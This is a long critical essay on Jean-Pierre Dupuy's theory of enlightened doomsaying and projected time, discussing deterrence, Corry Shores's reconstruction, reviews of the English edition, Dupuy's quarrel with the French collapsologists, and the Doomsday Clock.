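The strategist Bernard Brodie had already observed that deterrence works partly because people fear it may fail. Dupuy cites him in *MAD Made World*, an essay in Inference, but Brodie's observation makes sense without a loop in time. Dupuy also quotes Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who denies that deterrence protected humanity in the Cold War. "We lucked out," McNamara says, counting twenty or thirty close calls. If he is right, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that fear of the catastrophe prevents it.

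Dupuy's later writings also make the catastrophe sound much more certain than a small ε implies. In the introduction to the nuclear book, he holds that catastrophes on this scale are bound to occur once they become possible. In *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, he says that the nuclear apocalypse will necessarily happen but people can delay it, and that deterrence depends on nobody knowing the date. Yet in a passage quoted in The Philosophical Salon, he says the future contains both the escalation and its absence, so the adversaries "are not bound to destroy each other".

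Dupuy is also inconsistent about how long the delay can last. In *Economy and the Future*, he says that fate may forget about people for a very long time, "but not forever". In the introduction to the nuclear book, he says that people may be able to postpone the catastrophe forever. But if they do, it never happens, and it is hard to see how it was bound to happen.

Ordinary arithmetic explains why a small risk can feel like fate. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving one century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five. But if people halved the risk every year, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever. Whether the catastrophe is nearly certain depends on what people do, as it does in branching time.

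### Shores's reconstruction

Corry Shores, a philosopher in Ankara, has tried to explain how the parts of projected time fit together. His article appeared in July 2022, before the English translation, and he cites the twelve-chapter book from Seuil's French ebook.

In his version, the fixed point is a moment after the catastrophe. Someone speaking at time t1 says that by a later time, t3, the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place, at some unspecified moment in between. The statement is in the future perfect, the tense Noah uses when he talks about the day after tomorrow.

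Shores then explains Dupuy's distinction between causes and counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something else were different. In projected time, the present causes the future, but the future is counterfactually independent of the present. Whatever people did now, the future would be the same, just as Oedipus would have killed his father whatever his parents did to avoid it. The past, however, does depend counterfactually on the present. Shores points out that if he were in New York now, he couldn't have been in Ankara a second ago, although his present location doesn't cause his past one.

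Finally, the truth of a prediction can change over time. If t3 arrives without a catastrophe, the prediction becomes false from then on, though it was true at t1. Shores thinks this makes the model logically consistent.

It removes the contradiction but brings back Jonah's problem. Dupuy wanted a prophecy that could help to avert doom and still be true, and this one turns out false at t3. Listeners who understand the rule will know from the start that the prophecy may turn out false, which takes away much of the certainty that was meant to move them.

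Shores raises other difficulties in a note. He asks how the present can cause the future if a different present would not change it. If predictions keep failing when their dates arrive, the record of predictions and outcomes will start to look like a branching tree. He also asks why people couldn't fix on a good future and bring it about, as the French planners tried to do. Dupuy would presumably answer that a future without a catastrophe gives people nothing to fear.

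### Whether certainty makes people act

Dupuy recognises that people who are certain a catastrophe will come whatever they do may do nothing. According to Shores, this is one of Dupuy's reasons for not making the catastrophe itself the fixed point.

Dupuy's own stories suggest that people act when they believe in a danger and see a way out. In the Book of Jonah, the king of Nineveh orders his people to repent because God may yet relent. Noah's carpenter wants to make the prophecy false, so he must think that is possible. The "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which Dupuy uses against precaution, supports the same conclusion. If communities recognise a danger only when they think solutions exist, telling them it is inescapable could make them less willing to believe in it.

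Shores's main objection is that Dupuy says people must coordinate on a common image of the future, but companies and politicians who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who met five wealthy men to talk about the future of technology. The men spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. They readily believed in a catastrophe, and that belief led them to plan their own escape.

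Shores thinks that opposition this powerful could discourage everyone else from acting. He prefers a branching future, based on Gilles Deleuze's philosophy, in which people still have to fight over an undecided outcome. His model is the painter Francis Bacon, who threw paint at a canvas and built a new picture out of the accident. Activists would disrupt fossil fuel interests in a similar way and hope that the effects spread. Shores doesn't propose specific actions, so his alternative is no closer to a political programme than Dupuy's. But his objection is strong for climate change, where some people can expect to shelter from the worst. It is weaker for nuclear war, because even enemies who agree on nothing else may both fear destruction.

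The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas made a related complaint in *De l'incrédulité à l'action* (2008). As Shores reports it, Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics, and people who see how hard they would be to apply may do nothing and hope for luck. Pelopidas also doubts that people can fear a future catastrophe enough without having lived through a severe one, which is what they are trying to avoid.

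In his essay on tsunamis, Dupuy says that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". He wasn't replying to Pelopidas, but he concedes Pelopidas's main point. A philosopher doesn't have to write policy, but Dupuy recommends projected time because it is useful, not because it is true, so he needs to explain how it would change what people do.

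## Reviews and later readings, 2002 to 2025

The first French readers already had doubts about what Dupuy wants people to do. *Futuribles*, a French journal about possible futures, introduced Delannoy's review of the 2002 original by calling the book "essential reading". The editors were familiar with Illich's ideas and thought Dupuy went much further. They also welcomed his attack on what the French demographer Alfred Sauvy called "the refusal to see", because futurologists try to spot the sharp breaks that forecasters miss when they extrapolate from the past. But they couldn't tell what Dupuy's "even greater prudence" would consist of, and asked in brackets "but wherein?"

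Andrew McKenna and Matthew Childs, who reviewed the English edition more than twenty years later, let that question drop.

### McKenna: prophecy as rational ethics

McKenna's review appeared in February 2024 in the bulletin of a society that studies Girard's theory. He is therefore a friendly reader and part of the intended audience for the book's series. He confirms that Dupuy never mentions Girard, then introduces Girard's ideas himself, arguing that consumers imitate one another while believing their desires are their own.

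McKenna says the book offers a "strictly rational ethics" modelled on the story of Jonah, and that Dupuy isn't asking anyone to convert. The people of Nineveh escape because they look back at their present conduct from a future in which the city lies in ruins. McKenna adds that the Book of Jonah is central to the liturgy of Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, and that Leviticus prescribes offerings for people who sin without meaning to. This fits Dupuy's complaint that common-sense morality judges an act by whether it conforms to norms and not by its consequences.

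McKenna's main concern is climate change. He calls Dupuy's passage on ecosystems that suddenly tip into another state "a prescient summary of global warming". He also thinks it important that a few statesmen control nuclear weapons, whereas almost everyone in the world economy contributes to warming. That difference bears on Shores's objection about getting people to coordinate on a common image of the future, but McKenna does not pursue the connection.

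His best addition is the observation that phone apps now direct drivers away from traffic jams and so create new jams on the alternative routes. This is an everyday version of Dupuy's fixed-point problem. If an app tells every driver that a side road is clear, the drivers fill it and the forecast becomes false. To forecast correctly, the app would have to allow for how drivers would react and spread them over the routes so that nobody could save time by switching.

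McKenna quotes several of Dupuy's lines about the future side by side, as if they were equally demanding. Any supporter of precaution could accept the advice to "assume the likelihood of harm in order to avoid it", but hardly any would accept that "Catastrophe is engraved in our future". The description of doom as "a destiny we can avert" makes sense only with the whole theory of projected time. McKenna raises no objection to any of these lines.

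### Childs: which catastrophes?

Childs, of Wake Forest University, reviewed the book in 2025 for the journal KULT_online, as a contribution to catastrophe studies. Scholars in that field argue about when anyone can say "here is a catastrophe". Childs complains that official diagnoses tend to come after the fact. He hopes that Dupuy's account of time "may offer some practical steps" towards something better, but doesn't name any.

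He is more specific about chapter 4, on the autonomy of technology, which he applies to technocrats who rely on hypothetical future technologies to deal with environmental damage while still pursuing the growth that caused it. From this he concludes that Dupuy offers a way to break the paralysis over climate change. The example fits the chapter well, but explaining why people are stuck may not show them how to get unstuck.

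Childs finds "little to critique". He finds some explanations less clear than they might be, but thinks Dupuy usually makes up for this by restating the point. His one substantial request is for a fuller account of how natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes are related. Dupuy touches on the first two kinds, mostly while making other arguments, and does not discuss hybrids. Childs would accept either a theory that includes the categories or an argument that they are artificial.

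The publisher's description of Dupuy's book suggests that he had already supplied the second. According to the description, Dupuy examines catastrophes from earthquakes to Chernobyl and concludes that the traditional distinctions are "only becoming blurrier by the day". He gives a reason for thinking so in a passage of the French edition quoted by Defilippi (2021), in *L’Horloge de la fin du monde*. Human actions within society produce the new dangers, but people experience them as a threat from outside. This explains why people mistake their own work for fate, but it doesn't show that an earthquake and a reactor accident are the same kind of thing.

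The difference matters more to the theory than Childs suggests. A forecast can prevent a disaster only if people's reactions help to determine whether it happens. This is true of nuclear war but not of an earthquake, since a warning may persuade a city to strengthen its buildings but can't stop the ground from shaking. Many disasters have both human and natural causes, such as a flood that becomes deadly because people have built on the flood plain. Dupuy's loop between forecast and future would apply to people's decisions to build there, but not to the rain.

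Neither reviewer tests the loop itself, or asks whether a prophecy can help to avert doom and still be true.

### Dupuy against the collapsologists

In France, Dupuy had acquired unwanted followers among the "collapsologists", who hold that industrial society is heading for collapse. Their best-known book is *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* (2015), by Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy calls their cause just, since nobody can rule out a collapse, but thinks they misunderstand the purpose of a prophecy of doom.

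Dupuy's main example is Yves Cochet, who wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain within a few years of 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that Cochet only announces a fate. He argues that the public listens to the collapsologists, so what they say affects what happens, and a prophet who ignores this influence is likely to spread panic. A competent prophet would look for a fixed point, a forecast that still comes true after people react to it, which is harder to find when people will try to make the forecast false.

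Dupuy compares the collapsologists with the optimists who trust that humanity will muddle through as it always has. He argues that both make disaster more likely by giving people a reason to do nothing. He quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone certain of war helps to bring it about, while anyone certain of peace grows careless and drifts into war. For Jaspers, only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally. This is good advice, but following it does not seem to require projected time. Jaspers's clear-sighted person seems to treat war as a serious possibility, as people ordinarily do when they think of the future as branching.

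In a footnote, Dupuy complains that collapsologists credit him with the formula that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain. He calls the formula absurd and argues that it confuses the certain, which concerns what people know, with the necessary, which concerns what cannot fail to happen.

The complaint is partly fair. In the passages that Defilippi quotes from the 2002 book, Dupuy uses "certain" for what the evidence suggests and *inéluctable*, "inescapable", for how people should regard the catastrophe. But he also put "certain" in the French subtitle, and anyone who believes that a disaster is inescapable will presumably feel certain of it. A better defence is that elsewhere in the book Dupuy asks people to act *as if* the catastrophe were fated, so that they can avert it, and Cochet leaves out the "as if".

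Dupuy has kept insisting on this difference. In the *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes that the necessity he means "in no way amounts to fatalism". McKenna cites Dupuy's essay "The Prophecy of Doom Paradox", published the same year in a volume honouring the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver. As McKenna summarises it, Dupuy again argues against the collapsologists, and sees grounds for hope because a prophecy can cancel itself if people respond to it strongly enough.

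In 2020 Dupuy also explained that an event becomes necessary only when it happens, and that from then on it is true that it was always going to be necessary. This separates him from the fatalists, but it creates a problem. Before the event, nobody can truthfully say that the catastrophe is necessary, so the doomsayer is asking people to treat as settled something that can only be settled later.

### A smaller place for doom

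The 2020 article also revises the small probability, ε, that Dupuy had given the catastrophe in 2005. He now denies that the uncertainty has a probability, because probabilities require alternatives and his fixed future has none. Instead, he gives the catastrophe a "weight", which should be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a world nuclear war. He still borrows the word "indeterminacy" from quantum mechanics but declines to pursue the analogy because it would raise too many problems.

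By calling ε a weight rather than a probability, Dupuy avoids the objection that it is just an ordinary chance of disaster, but he doesn't explain what such a weight is or how anyone would reduce it. An essay in The Philosophical Salon draws a sweeping lesson from Dupuy, that "the standard logic of probability no longer applies" when an apocalypse is in sight. But a government choosing between two ways of reducing the danger would still want to know which reduces it more.

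Dupuy's illustrations, such as the near miss, are more helpful. His daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same Air France flight disappeared at sea, and he was still shaken years later. He doubts he would have felt the same if she had flown a month or a year earlier, though she would have been just as safe. He thinks that in a near miss the catastrophe is somehow present even though it didn't happen.

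He uses this to answer McNamara, who put humanity's survival of the Cold War down to luck. Dupuy suggests that the repeated close calls may have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent. This also partly answers Pelopidas's doubt that people can fear a catastrophe enough without having lived through one. But a close call can frighten only those who hear about it, and a policy that needs regular close calls is dangerous. There is also no obvious equivalent for the climate, where damage builds up gradually, without identifiable close calls.

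His other illustration is Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which the police stop crimes that three seers have foreseen. When the seers disagree, the dissenting forecast stays on record beside the majority's. Dupuy thinks a prophecy of doom should likewise announce happiness, with the disaster showing through like a watermark. Noah, by contrast, tells his neighbours that they are dead. If the main message is that people will escape, "doomsaying" is an odd name for it, and people could easily return to the disbelief that Dupuy set out to overcome.

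A further difficulty is whether the method can work when people know about it. Dupuy says a lone prophet's method works best when people don't realise they are part of it. He prefers a more democratic version, in which a group adopts an image of the future as a shared convention and everybody knows that the future depends on what they do. French planning worked this way, but the planners were offering growth. It is less clear that people could be frightened by a doom they had agreed to treat as fixed.

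### Was the quarrel a misunderstanding?

In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* (2025), Declerck and Macraigne argue that Dupuy's dispute with Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded. They think both sides misunderstood each other, the two collapsologists in taking up Dupuy's ideas and Dupuy in rejecting theirs. Dupuy's 2020 article gives their argument some support. The fatalistic lines he quotes there are Cochet's, and he cites Servigne and Stevens only for their use of Jonas's defence of alarmists, which he says the collapsologists quote incompletely.

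As an alternative, Declerck and Macraigne turn to Gaston Berger, a French pioneer of thinking about the future, who distinguished events from situations. Nuclear war would be an event, with a before and an after, and people can imagine looking back on it. Ecological decline may be more like a situation that people already live in. The distinction exposes a gap in Dupuy's theory, because prophecy can't prevent any part of a catastrophe that has already happened. Gillouard (2020), in *L’éthique en temps de catastrophe*, raises the same issue when he compares Dupuy with Jonas, the collapsologists and others, asking whether each places the catastrophe in the future or in the present.

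### The Doomsday Clock

Defilippi identifies the Doomsday Clock as an example of enlightened doomsaying in practice. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses the clock to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the magazine's cover in 1947 and set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her as a design. The *Bulletin* moved it to two minutes in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and back to seventeen in 1991, after a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. Since 2007 the *Bulletin* has explicitly taken climate change into account when setting the clock. By January 2020 the clock stood at a hundred seconds to midnight.

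Defilippi thinks the Doomsday Clock narrows the gap between knowing and believing, because it turns a confusing mass of dangers into an image that people can feel. Defilippi also thinks it uses fear to serve reason, as Jonas wanted. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, spoke of trying to "frighten men into rationality". Defilippi adds that the clock's countdown makes people look back at the present from the end.

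The Doomsday Clock most resembles Dupuy's theory in its treatment of belief and fear. It fits his account of time badly, because its hands can go backwards. One of the magazine's recent slogans was "Turn Back the Clock". Defilippi rightly sees this as a safeguard against fatalism, but a future that moves nearer or further away as people act is the ordinary open future. The scientists are giving the kind of warning Dupuy calls prevention, since they don't claim that midnight will come.

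Defilippi calls the clock a successful example mainly because its editors have kept adapting it to new threats, and says its cultural impact still needs study. We can't tell from its history whether it changes what governments do. The 1991 move followed the treaty, so the clock was recording an improvement that had already happened. Fear may well make people act, but it can lead them to arm as well as to disarm. In 1953, when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight, Rabinowitch himself thought that complete nuclear disarmament had become much less likely and that the realistic course was to strengthen the West's military power.

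Defilippi warns of a "despotic" catastrophism, in which governments use the countdown to justify sacrificing individual liberties to the survival of humanity. Economic and political interests that helped create the dangers could use the same language. Dupuy's lone prophet would be useful to a despotic government, since his method works best on people who don't know about it.
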